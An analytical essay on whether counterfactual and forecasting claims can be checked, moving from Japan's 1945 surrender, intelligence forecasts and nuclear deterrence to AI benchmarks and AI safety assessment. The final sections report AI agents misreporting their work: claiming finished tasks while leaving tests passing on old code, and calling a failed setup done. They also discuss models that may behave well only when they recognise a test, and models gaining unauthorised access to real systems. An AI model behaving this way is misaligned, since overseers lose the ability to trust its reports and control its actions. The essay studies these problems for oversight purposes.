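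In July 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study of what air power had achieved, concluded that Japan would "certainly" have surrendered before the end of 1945, and "in all probability" before 1 November, without the atomic bombs, Soviet entry into the war or any plan to invade. Its staff relied on economic data and interviews with surviving leaders and ordinary people. The average diet had fallen from about 2,000 calories a day before the war to 1,680, and just before the surrender 68% of the population thought Japan could not win.

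Other parts of the same report make that "certainly" hard to accept. Japan's rulers treated public opinion as one consideration among many, and most people would probably have gone on facing death if the emperor had ordered it. The six members of the supreme war council were split three to three over surrendering unconditionally, and neither Hiroshima nor the Soviet attack changed that. The prime minister used the fear of more atomic bombs to bring in the emperor, who broke the tie. So the bombs helped end a deadlock that the Survey's staff were sure would have ended anyway. The staff were also judging the importance of air power, and according to a guide to the literature from the US Army Heritage and Education Center, the tone of the Survey's reports tends to reflect their writers' biases.

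The historians Sadao Asada and Richard Frank argue that Hiroshima did more than the Soviet attack to bring about Japan's surrender. Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, argues the opposite. He thinks Soviet entry alone might have ended the war before November, while the bombs alone would not have. His view also conflicts with the Survey's, because if Japan would have fought on after two atomic bombs without a Soviet attack, it would hardly have surrendered sooner with neither.

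Much of their disagreement concerns a few days and a few documents. On 8 August the emperor told Shigenori Togo, the foreign minister, that Japan should not miss the chance to end the war by bargaining for better conditions. Asada adds in brackets that the emperor meant bargaining "with the Allied powers", which would make Hiroshima a turning point. Hasegawa replies that Japan was then bargaining only with the Soviet government, whose help it wanted in arranging a peace. He cites an urgent telegram that Togo sent to his ambassador in Moscow on 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, demanding a reply from the Soviets, so the old policy was evidently still in force.

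Asada and Frank also rely on the emperor's reported mention of the atomic bomb at the conference on the night of 9 August. But Hasegawa traces this report to a single log, kept by an officer who wasn't in the room and probably heard about it from his brother-in-law, the army minister. None of the people present recalled the remark. Since both historians rely on the same log, their citations count as only one piece of second-hand evidence.

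The leaders' explanations changed with the audience. The emperor's announcement to the public on 15 August mentioned a cruel new bomb but not the Soviet Union. Two days later, his message to soldiers and sailors gave Soviet entry into the war as a reason and left out the bomb. Koichi Kido, his closest adviser, is on record as believing that the atomic bomb alone could have ended the war, but in 1967 he called both the bomb and the Soviet attack crucial.

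Physical evidence also has gaps. Bernstein (2023), in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History*, examines a recent argument that fuel shortages had already paralysed Japan's forces. Working from the Survey's figures, he estimates that Japan would have had about 608,000 barrels of aviation fuel left in November, while 11,000 suicide flights would have needed only about 60,000. But American investigators could locate only 316,000 barrels after the war, and nobody knows how much of the fuel would have reached the planes. Even better figures would not settle whether Japan would have surrendered, because surrender is a political decision, Bernstein argues, and leaders often deny or play down a defeat that is obvious from the economic data. He thinks Japan might well have surrendered before November if the Americans had softened their terms and waited for the Soviets.

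Frank's claim about the alternatives is more cautious than the Survey's. He told The Moscow Times that they "carried no guarantee as to when they would end the war" and would have killed more people.

### What traces can't reach

Togo's telegram is a trace in Cleland's sense, and it has changed how historians can read the days after Hiroshima. But a surrender in October 1945 left no traces, because it never happened. To say anything about it, a historian has to reconstruct Japan's situation in early August, imagine it without the bombs, and use general knowledge of how governments behave to infer what would have happened next.

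Traces help with reconstructing the past, but they hardly help with working forward from causes to effects. By Cleland's own account, causes fix their effects much less securely than traces fix the past. In one of her examples, a short circuit sets a house on fire, and an investigator can often identify the short circuit from the ashes. Someone who knew only about the short circuit could not have predicted that the house would burn down, since that also depended on what was lying near the wire and who was at home. A reader who knows everything that was in the Japanese archives on 5 August 1945 is in much the same position when working forward from that date.

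There is a good case that reality could confirm such a claim, at least indirectly. People who reject every claim about what would have happened must also give up most claims about causes, because saying that the asteroid killed the dinosaurs partly means that they would otherwise have lived on. Many claims about what would have happened are also beyond serious doubt. If the baseball had missed the window, the glass would have stayed in its frame, and anyone can check the general pattern by looking at windows that baseballs haven't hit. Evidence bears on harder cases too. The Survey's claim would become much more believable if a historian found an order from the emperor, dated 5 August, to accept the Allies' terms.

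The first objection is that the claim is ambiguous. "Without the atomic bombs" could describe a world in which the bombs failed to work, or one in which President Truman held them back and promised that Japan could keep its emperor. Hasegawa thinks that such a promise, along with Stalin's signature on the Allies' demand for surrender, might have ended the war sooner. So the answer may depend on why there were no bombs. Even if the claim specified the reason, the outcome depended on an evenly divided council and a hesitant emperor, so there may have been only a chance of surrender by November. No observation could show directly whether that chance was 40% or 80%.

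We also know much less about surrenders in general than about windows. The Survey's staff warned that the Pacific war was unique in many respects and that its lessons might not apply elsewhere. For the same reason, we can learn only a limited amount about Japan from other wars. Germany, the nearest comparison, fought on until Allied armies had overrun most of the country. That counts somewhat against the Survey, but it is only one case, with a different government and geography.

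Causal knowledge checked in similar cases can support a claim about what would have happened, and the support is stronger when there are more such cases. There are millions for windows, but so few for Japan that an honest answer has to be a wide range of probabilities. Anyone who gave such a range would have made no error for reality to correct, but the Survey's "certainly" was overconfident, and that error lasted. Hasegawa describes the Survey's conclusion as the foundation of later historians' argument that the bombs were unnecessary. Critics did weaken the conclusion, using evidence about what Japan's leaders said and did. The claim that deterrence prevented a particular war has the same structure.

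### What history tests for AI measure

The best-known test of language models on world history, HiST-LLM (2024), draws on the Seshat Global History Databank, compiled by scholars to compare past societies. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), the databank contains 36,000 data points on more than 600 societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that seven models from OpenAI, Meta's Llama family and Google's Gemini family answered between 33.6% and 46% of the test's multiple-choice questions correctly. They did better than random guessing but fell well short of expert knowledge.

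Those models are now old. One newer benchmark, *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), uses the history paper of the Matura, Poland's school-leaving exam, with an experienced Matura examiner as the human expert.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a test closer to historians' own work, with questions about the Chinese imperial examinations and the 1,300 years of history around them. It argues that existing benchmarks mostly test basic knowledge or the understanding of words, while historical research also requires reasoning from evidence. Even the best models struggled with complex research questions. This counts a little against the shared-reasoning argument, though a model can also fail such questions because it lacks the facts. Comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones on the same historical questions would give better evidence, but *Reasoning4Sciences*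 found that nobody had done this systematically.

All these tests need an answer key. For the date of a treaty, the key is a fact confirmed by many surviving documents. For how an ancient state was organised, the key is often scholars' judgment based on thin evidence, and a model that disagrees is marked wrong even if it is right. Scholars can agree on a mistaken view for decades. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists did not accept it until the 1960s. A test written in 1950 that used the majority opinion of geologists as its key would have marked the right answer wrong.

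Geologists could at least correct such an answer key once they found bands of reversed magnetism on the Atlantic floor. For a question about whether Japan would have surrendered by November 1945, a panel of historians would have to write the key, and a panel led by Hasegawa would mark some answers differently from one led by Frank. Examiners could instead check the evidence a model cites, such as whether Togo sent that telegram on 7 August. A model trained this way would learn to cite documents accurately, but the examiners still would not be marking its estimate of the chance of surrender.

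## Intelligence estimates and whether deterrence works

Governments pay intelligence analysts to forecast events abroad, explain them, and judge what a policy would lead to. As with inflation, events settle many of the forecasts within months but seldom settle the explanations.

### A Canadian unit's forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts in reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. In the internal versions, the analysts gave most forecasts a probability on a scale from 0 to 10, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' unit then determined whether the forecast events had happened. They coded separate sets of forecasts, plus 50 in common, and agreed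 on 90% of those 50.

The analysts' forecasts were very accurate. They scored 0.94 for telling events that happened from events that didn't, on the same scale as the nuclear and border forecasts, where guessing scores 0.5. Their average Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better), while always stating the overall frequency of such events would have scored 0.240. The forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's 2005 study, though the two groups answered different questions.

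The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Events they rated as likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they rated as unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that raising the odds to the power of 2.2 cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. This adjustment changes a forecast of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, to about 11 to 1, or 92%. They chose the adjustment to fit these same forecasts, so it would probably improve new ones less.

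Intelligence organisations seldom track how accurate their forecasts are, so these analysts became accurate without the kind of feedback that a model gets in training. This gives some support to the shared-reasoning argument. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were careful because they had to defend their judgments to managers and sceptical officials. The analysts also got a good deal of informal feedback, because they saw many of the events unfold in the news within a year. But watching the news would not have shown them that they were underconfident, which is visible only in a tally of many forecasts.

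Supervision may even have encouraged underconfidence. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticises agencies for training analysts to avoid overconfidence while almost ignoring underconfidence, which could make their estimates too vague to be useful. A manager who can't check a judgment's accuracy can still approve of its cautious tone, and that approval may stand in for feedback from events.

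These results cover only 1,514 of the 3,881 judgments in the reports, or 39%. Mandel and Barnes did not score explanations, such as the probable cause of a recent event (a quarter of the judgments), or conditional forecasts about what would follow if something else happened first (another 15%). From the remaining 2,315 forecasts, they excluded 372 because the wording was too vague to convert to a number, 381 because the outcome was ambiguous, and 48 for other reasons.

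Filling in middling values for the vague forecasts or the ambiguous outcomes worsened the average Brier score only slightly, to 0.097 or 0.090. The good scores also do not seem to come mainly from easy topics, according to *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), which examined 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" and again found underconfidence. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* argues that agencies could score far more of their work, including judgments about present affairs. That would help with an estimate of whether a country has a secret weapons programme, for example, if inspectors later get in, but much less with an explanation of why a war did not happen.

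### Has nuclear deterrence prevented a great-power war?

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. Since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, no two great powers with nuclear weapons have fought a full-scale war. Nuclear deterrence could explain this record, but so could memories of the Second World War, the settled division of Europe, trade, or luck.

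How strongly the long peace supports deterrence depends on how likely war would otherwise have been. Suppose that the chance of a great-power war would be 1% a year without nuclear weapons, and that deterrence, if it works, reduces this to 0.2%. Eighty years of peace then have a probability of 0.998⁸⁰, or 0.85, if deterrence works and 0.99⁸⁰, or 0.45, if it doesn't, so the peace multiplies the odds in favour of deterrence by only 1.9. If the chance without nuclear weapons were 3% a year, the same peace would multiply the odds by almost 10. The two sides disagree about how likely war would have been without nuclear weapons, and this can't be inferred from the peace itself.

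Statistical studies try to measure whether nuclear weapons deter war by comparing pairs of countries that both have them with pairs that don't. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 pairs, and most of these pairs, such as Britain and France, have no quarrel that could lead to war. Countries also tend to build the bomb because they fear a particular enemy, so the nuclear pairs include some of the most hostile in the world. Researchers will underrate deterrence unless they correct for this, and to do so they have to estimate how likely those enemies were to fight without nuclear weapons.

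With so few cases, the way one conflict is classified can change the result. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons. Researchers commonly define a war as a conflict with at least 1,000 deaths, and estimates for Kargil range from below that number to above it, so whether it counts as a war depends on the estimate used. Believers in deterrence can point out that the fighting stayed limited, while sceptics can respond that it still happened. Neither country was a great power, so any lesson from Kargil might not apply to great powers.

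Near misses provide more cases but are just as hard to interpret. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. This could show that deterrence included enough human caution to survive a fault, or that peace depended on who was working that night. A historian would need to know how likely another officer was to report an attack, and how likely Soviet leaders were to launch in response, to decide between these readings.

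False alarms also show that nuclear weapons create a danger, but the weapons may still have prevented a conventional war. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is similarly hard to interpret. Archives show that Kennedy and Khrushchev held back partly because they feared nuclear war, which supports the case for deterrence. But the crisis was about Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, so it would not have happened without nuclear weapons.

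A nuclear war between great powers would refute the claim that deterrence can be relied on. It might also kill most of the people who could have learned from it, including anyone who would have trained an AI on the outcome. Someone could still argue that deterrence had prevented several earlier wars.

People can survive and study failures of conventional deterrence. *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory* (Cohen and Davis, 2012) describes how the US government assumed until 6 October 1973 that Israel's military superiority would deter Egypt and Syria, despite considerable intelligence pointing to an attack. Until then, each day without an attack had seemed to confirm the assumption.

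### When experience teaches and when it misleads

The psychologists Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), tried to work out when to trust an expert's intuition. They started with opposite attitudes to it. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions almost instantly. Kahneman, assessing officer candidates for the Israeli army, had felt sure he could tell who would do well, until results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless.

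Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some signs reliably predict outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test comes back positive. Kahneman and Klein add that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuitions are right.

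Forecasts for the next few months in a familiar region come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Governments and armed groups have habits, and an analyst who follows them for years sees many predictions turn out right or wrong. Kahneman and Klein cited a 1992 review that listed intelligence analysts, along with stockbrokers, among experienced professionals who perform poorly, and they thought long-term political forecasting was impossible. The Canadian results and the nuclear experts' success over 25 years suggest that they were too pessimistic.

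They were probably right, though, that an expert can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. Analysts may get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks, but feedback on their long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The confidence they earn on short-term questions can carry over to questions where they lack that skill.

Judgments about nuclear deterrence may meet the condition of regularity, since leaders who face retaliation might well behave in predictable ways. But they fail the condition of practice, because nobody has watched many nuclear confrontations end in different ways. This lack of experience matters even if, as a defender of deterrence could object, the case for it rests on explicit argument rather than intuition. A sound argument doesn't need years of practice, but this one depends on how frightened leaders behave in a crisis, which people would need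 experience to judge correctly.

Feedback can also be quick and clear but misleading. Robin Hogarth, who studies judgment, calls a learning environment "kind" when feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" when it is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century doctor in New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid in its early stages. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his predictions came true because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next.

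A training algorithm that rewarded accurate forecasts would have scored this doctor highly. His belief about what tongues revealed was wrong, but acting on it made his predictions come true, so the results never corrected him. A more capable doctor might have compared his patients with patients nobody had touched. That supports the claim that capable minds can correct such beliefs, but rewarding the original doctor for accurate forecasts would not have led him to make the comparison.

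Hogarth and colleagues trace errors like this to a mismatch between the cases people learn from and the cases they have to judge. The Canadian analysts learned from political events much like the ones they had to forecast next. By contrast, someone who studies only surviving companies will overestimate a new company's chances, and studying more survivors may not help. The record of nuclear deterrence could be biased in the same way, because a society that suffered a catastrophic failure of deterrence might have nobody left to study the failure. Training a model on more text from the years of peace would not remove that bias.

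### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can prevent the attack it predicts, unlike the typhoid doctor's predictions, which caused the outcome. In spring 1973, Egyptian military preparations led Israel to put its army on alert and call up some reservists. No attack came. The alert may have discouraged Egypt, or Egypt may not have meant to attack then. Israel's head of military intelligence had thought war unlikely, and the outcome made him look right. When similar signs appeared that autumn, Israel was slower to mobilise, and the attack took it by surprise.

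Suppose analysts issue ten warnings, and five of them concern attacks that will happen unless the government prepares. It prepares all ten times and deters four of the five attacks. One warning then appears correct, and nine appear to be false alarms. A model trained on these outcomes would learn to put the chance of attack at 10%, which is correct when the government prepares. But an official deciding *whether* to prepare needs the chance of attack without preparation, which is 50%. If officials trust the lower figure and stop preparing, about five of the next ten warnings will be followed by an attack.

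The official needs a conditional forecast, one of the kinds of judgment that Mandel and Barnes did not score. A government could measure the accuracy of such forecasts directly only by ignoring some warnings at random, much as a drug trial withholds the drug from some patients. No government is likely to do that with warnings of invasion. Handel (1977) argued in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* that more information doesn't necessarily prevent surprise, and that armies should plan on having no warning at all.

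### What AI strategic advice is scored against

Researchers who test language models on military questions usually can't carry out the advice and see what happens, so they need another standard. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models the documents for ten invented crises and asked for the analysis that a military staff writes before it makes a plan. A judge model checked the answers against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. The best model met 62% of them. Across the main models tested, answers met 58% of the requirements stated outright in one document, but only 33% of those the model had to infer.

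Human planners often disagreed about whether an answer met a requirement. Four planners marked the same 190 items and split two against two on 26. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that higher scores mean better analyses, and they had no human-written analyses for comparison. Training on these scores could teach a model to include what planners look for, whether or not plans based on its analyses would work.

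*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) draws 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. It uses a rubric to score models' tactical advice on target selection, use of resources, timing and protection of forces, and separately measures how often the advice complies with the laws of war. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) also examines legal and moral risk, in simulations where models choose a series of actions. It is often easier to tell whether a proposed strike is lawful than whether it would help win a war, though some legal questions are hard.

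*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models on nuclear policy without an answer key. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the details, asked each version five times, and compared the choices. On questions about escalation, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

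*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compares nine models' advice in an invented conflict when only the language changes. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. The advice shouldn't depend on the language, so researchers can recognize this as a flaw without knowing what the right advice is.

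Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, did have outcomes to check predictions against. Three models played 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another or copies of themselves, and each turn they predicted their opponent's next move. In games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000. The model won all of those games against other models, but only a third of its games with a deadline.

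The players in these games were language models, and their threats provoked escalation more often than they made the opponent back down. This would be evidence against deterrence if governments behaved the same way, but the models' training data probably included the work of the strategists whose theories Payne was testing. Training on thousands of such games could make a model much better at predicting other language models without making it any better at predicting governments.

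## Judging whether the next AI system is safe

A company that releases a new AI model can't fully test in advance whether it will turn against its users, just as a country that relies on nuclear deterrence can't fully test whether it will work. Months of good behaviour prove little, because a model with harmful aims might behave well until it had a real chance of success. If the model does have harmful aims, the first clear evidence could be a disaster. Overly cautious mistakes also go uncorrected, because if a company never releases a model it wrongly judged dangerous, nobody finds out that the model was safe.

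AI companies now use their models for some of the research behind this decision. They need models that judge safety well, but they have almost no verdicts to train them on.

### A probability with no outcome to score

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) examines a popular plan for making very advanced AI safe. All four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Under the plan, today's AI agents do safety research on the next generation of agents. Once people are satisfied that the new generation is safe, it does the same for its successor, and so on.

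Each round must end with an estimate of the probability, given all the evidence, that the next agent isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The paper calls this estimate an overall safety assessment. It can justify a release only if the estimated risk is low and the estimate is calibrated.

Checking an assessor's calibration takes many outcomes, as it does with forecasts of rare disasters. If each new agent has a 5% chance of scheming and an assessor always says 1%, it would take about 460 independent outcomes to detect the error reliably. A company releases a few generations a year and may never learn for certain whether any of them was scheming.

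The assessment therefore depends on judgment, and Bowkis and colleagues try to identify which judgments are the problem. Some research tasks are "crisp", meaning that experts can verify success, as with a proof or a piece of working code. Others are "fuzzy" and have no clear criteria. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people agree on which photographs contain a bus, even though it is hard to write down what makes something look like one. The dangerous tasks are both fuzzy and hard to supervise, because human judgment about them is systematically flawed.

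One such task is deciding what a test implies. Researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they study substitutes, such as its answers to questions designed to test honesty, its internal activity, or the behaviour of weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about what the model would do if it could cause serious harm. Another such task is combining many results into one probability.

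Like the geologists who rejected continental drift, nineteenth-century physicists were wrong for decades. They believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. Later work corrected them, and the delay did no harm. But if a company is wrong about whether a powerful model is safe, it may have released the model before anyone notices the mistake.

### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can fail because some of the results are wrong, for instance if an agent misreads its own experiment and no reviewer notices. It can also fail when the uncertainty stated in every paper is correct but the assessor combines the papers badly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

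Suppose, for example, that an assessor starts with a 50% chance that the agent is scheming and an 80% chance that the theory is right. A safe agent always passes the test in each paper. A scheming agent passes each test half the time if the theory is right, but always passes if the theory is wrong, because the tests then measure nothing relevant.

For a single paper, a scheming agent's chance of passing is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. An assessor who treats the papers as independent puts the chance of its passing all ten at 0.6¹⁰, or 0.006, and concludes that the chance of scheming is 0.006/1.006, about 0.6%. But the theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten, so the correct figure is

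0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201,

which gives a chance of scheming of 0.201/1.201, or about 17%. That is 28 times as high.

| Papers, all reassuring | Chance of scheming if the papers were independent | Chance of scheming with the shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 5 | 7% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 17% |

The assessor's estimate of the risk is far too low, even after allowing for a 20% chance that each paper is worthless. More papers of the same kind make the error worse, because the estimated risk keeps falling while the real risk stays the same. One more paper based on a different theory, with the same 80% chance of being right, would cut the risk from 17% to 11%.

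In this example, the assessor could find the shared theory by reading the papers. Real connections can be harder to spot. Agents built from the same model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, and human reviewers share biases too. AI agents can also produce far more papers than people can, so the assessor has less time to look for each of a larger number of connections.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a real assessment combines evidence. Anthropic concludes that severe misalignment (a model having goals its developers didn't intend) is very unlikely to be present throughout its models without anyone knowing. It supports this with four weaker claims. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Deliberate attempts to train misaligned models and a review of how the company trained the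 current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

Several moderately reassuring results can together justify high confidence that a system is safe if each would be misleading for a different reason. But if models behave well whenever they recognise a test, the tests of current models and much of the experience with earlier ones could mislead in the same way. Anthropic says that one limitation of the report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

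### How approval hides mistakes

People also make mistakes in safety research, but Bowkis and colleagues expect worse from AI, mainly because training by human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.

If an agent's work contains 50 obvious mistakes and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, they catch 50 in all. If training then reduces each kind by the percentage that reviewers caught, 5 obvious mistakes and 45 subtle ones remain. At the same catch rates, reviewers find only 9 mistakes in the next batch of work, so the agent appears to have improved by 82%, but the number they miss has fallen only from 50 to 41. The share of mistakes they catch has also fallen, from 50% to 18%.

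This is a mild version, because the training reduced both kinds. But if a subtle mistake makes the work look more impressive, training on approval will make that mistake more common.

AI agents can also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could read the name. And a solution for very advanced AI might depend on arguments that people can't follow.

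Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways to train agents for these tasks. One is to train them on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill transfers. Defenders of this approach point out that models already write well, though nobody can define good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that readers can recognise good writing, so graders can train it directly, without relying on transfer. But suppose developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest, and they train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent will learn to predict misleading results.

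The alternative is to make checking easier, which researchers call scalable oversight. In one version, two AI agents debate a claim until they reach a single disputed step that a person can judge. This suits a chain of deductions, where one wrong step is enough to refute the conclusion. But a safety assessment is a set of correlated probabilities, and existing methods cannot combine these well after people have judged each part.

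### Carlsmith's case for optimism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful, because he thinks people can evaluate a large part of safety research quite well. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge the results:

- In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a precise measure has improved. Much of the work on making AI more capable is like this.
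- In "normal science", they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether the mathematics is correct. Biology and physics are typical examples.
- In "conceptual research", they can't rely mainly on experiments or proofs and have to think the question through. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

People have generally judged normal science well, but they have a much weaker record of agreeing on conceptual questions. Carlsmith thinks a lot of safety research is normal science, so developers should be able to tell whether AI agents are doing it well. The agents could then run a huge number of experiments on the methods needed for the rest of safety research, such as ways to detect scheming or to predict how a model will behave on tasks nobody can grade. He adds that evaluation problems also hold back profitable uses of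 AI, so companies have commercial reasons to work on them, although their solutions might come too late.

This is a good reason to expect progress, and Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments of this sort. Researchers could give agents problems that scientists solved after the agents' training text ended, so that the right answers are known but the agents haven't seen them. They could also ask agents to forecast groups of related events, to score how well the agents handle correlation.

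But even an assessment based entirely on sound experiments can require a conceptual judgment at the end. Researchers might show that a method finds hidden goals they deliberately trained into a small model. That is normal science, and other laboratories can repeat it. But the experiment alone can't show whether the method would also find a goal that arose by accident in a much more capable model. Carlsmith accepts that conceptual work may remain hard to evaluate, so he and Bowkis and colleagues disagree mostly about how far empirical work will reduce the problem.

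### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither.

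Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July. They agreed mainly because those models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because they trusted the company's safeguards or its alignment training. They could not confirm that the models were aligned and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

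What a model *can* do and what it *would* do are both questions of fact, but the reviewers were much more willing to rely on an answer about ability. Ability is easier to check, since researchers can set a hard task and see whether the model completes it, although a model might conceal what it can do. The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable. The company then has to rely on claims about what the model would do, which METR could not confirm.

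A method that might fail to detect a high risk provides little evidence when it finds a low one. Suppose a company's method gives the answer "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. Someone who was 80% confident beforehand that the risk was low should be only 83% confident after seeing that answer.

Recent cybersecurity incidents have already led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth,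 a January incident that Anthropic discovered only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic therefore already had relevant evidence in its files when it rated the risk "very low" in February.

The evidence was also ambiguous, because an attack on what appears to be a practice target isn't clearly a sign of bad aims. Claude was told in the test instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic told Congress that this error explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later backed away from that claim, according to a list of criticisms in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

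Greater access doesn't necessarily resolve such ambiguity. METR has also examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because very fast progress could outrun safety work. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic provided extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the important evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Readers can't try to combine it themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

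Anthropic's warning sign for this risk is progress at twice the pace from before AI began to help. Measuring that requires estimating how fast the company would have advanced without AI, a counterfactual question like the one about Japan's surrender. Anthropic thought its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the July models had already passed an early-warning threshold.

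### Agents that oversell their work

If approval hides mistakes in the way Bowkis and colleagues describe, the problem should already affect the agents that people use for research. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported in April 2026 that it does. His essay, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, mostly describes his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

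He found that on large or difficult tasks, the models often stopped early, said they had finished, and played down what was missing. He once asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. It wrote new versions of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new versions. It then described the result as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. Another time, an agent ran a script to set up some computers, saw error messages showing that it had failed, and told him the job was done.

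Having another AI review the work helped only partly. Reviewers sometimes believed a misleading write-up even when Greenblatt had told them which kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated could also get better reviews than runs that made real progress, because they appeared to have achieved more. The models seemed to Greenblatt to barely try on the tasks that were hardest to check, such as conceptual work and writing.

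Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. If a grader penalises a visible failure but overlooks a missing part, the model gets a better score by skipping the part it might get wrong and not mentioning it. Training on many such tasks would then produce a general tendency to try to appear successful. He doubts that the models have a coherent hidden goal or are trying to sabotage anyone's work. He suspects that their failure to try on the hardest-to-check tasks has a partly separate cause.

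His evidence is detailed, but it comes mostly from his own use, which he says is unusual. He gives agents very hard tasks and lets them run for a long time without supervision, which probably brings out their worst behaviour. He did not inspect Anthropic's training, so he inferred the cause from what the models did. Some of the failures may also come from a lack of ability.

Greenblatt made three predictions that would partly test his view. He gave a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he described would be much reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and no program can check the answer. By April 2027 he should be able to judge the first two predictions fairly well. The third will be harder to judge,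 because a model that had learned to hide its failures better on such tasks would look like one that had stopped failing.

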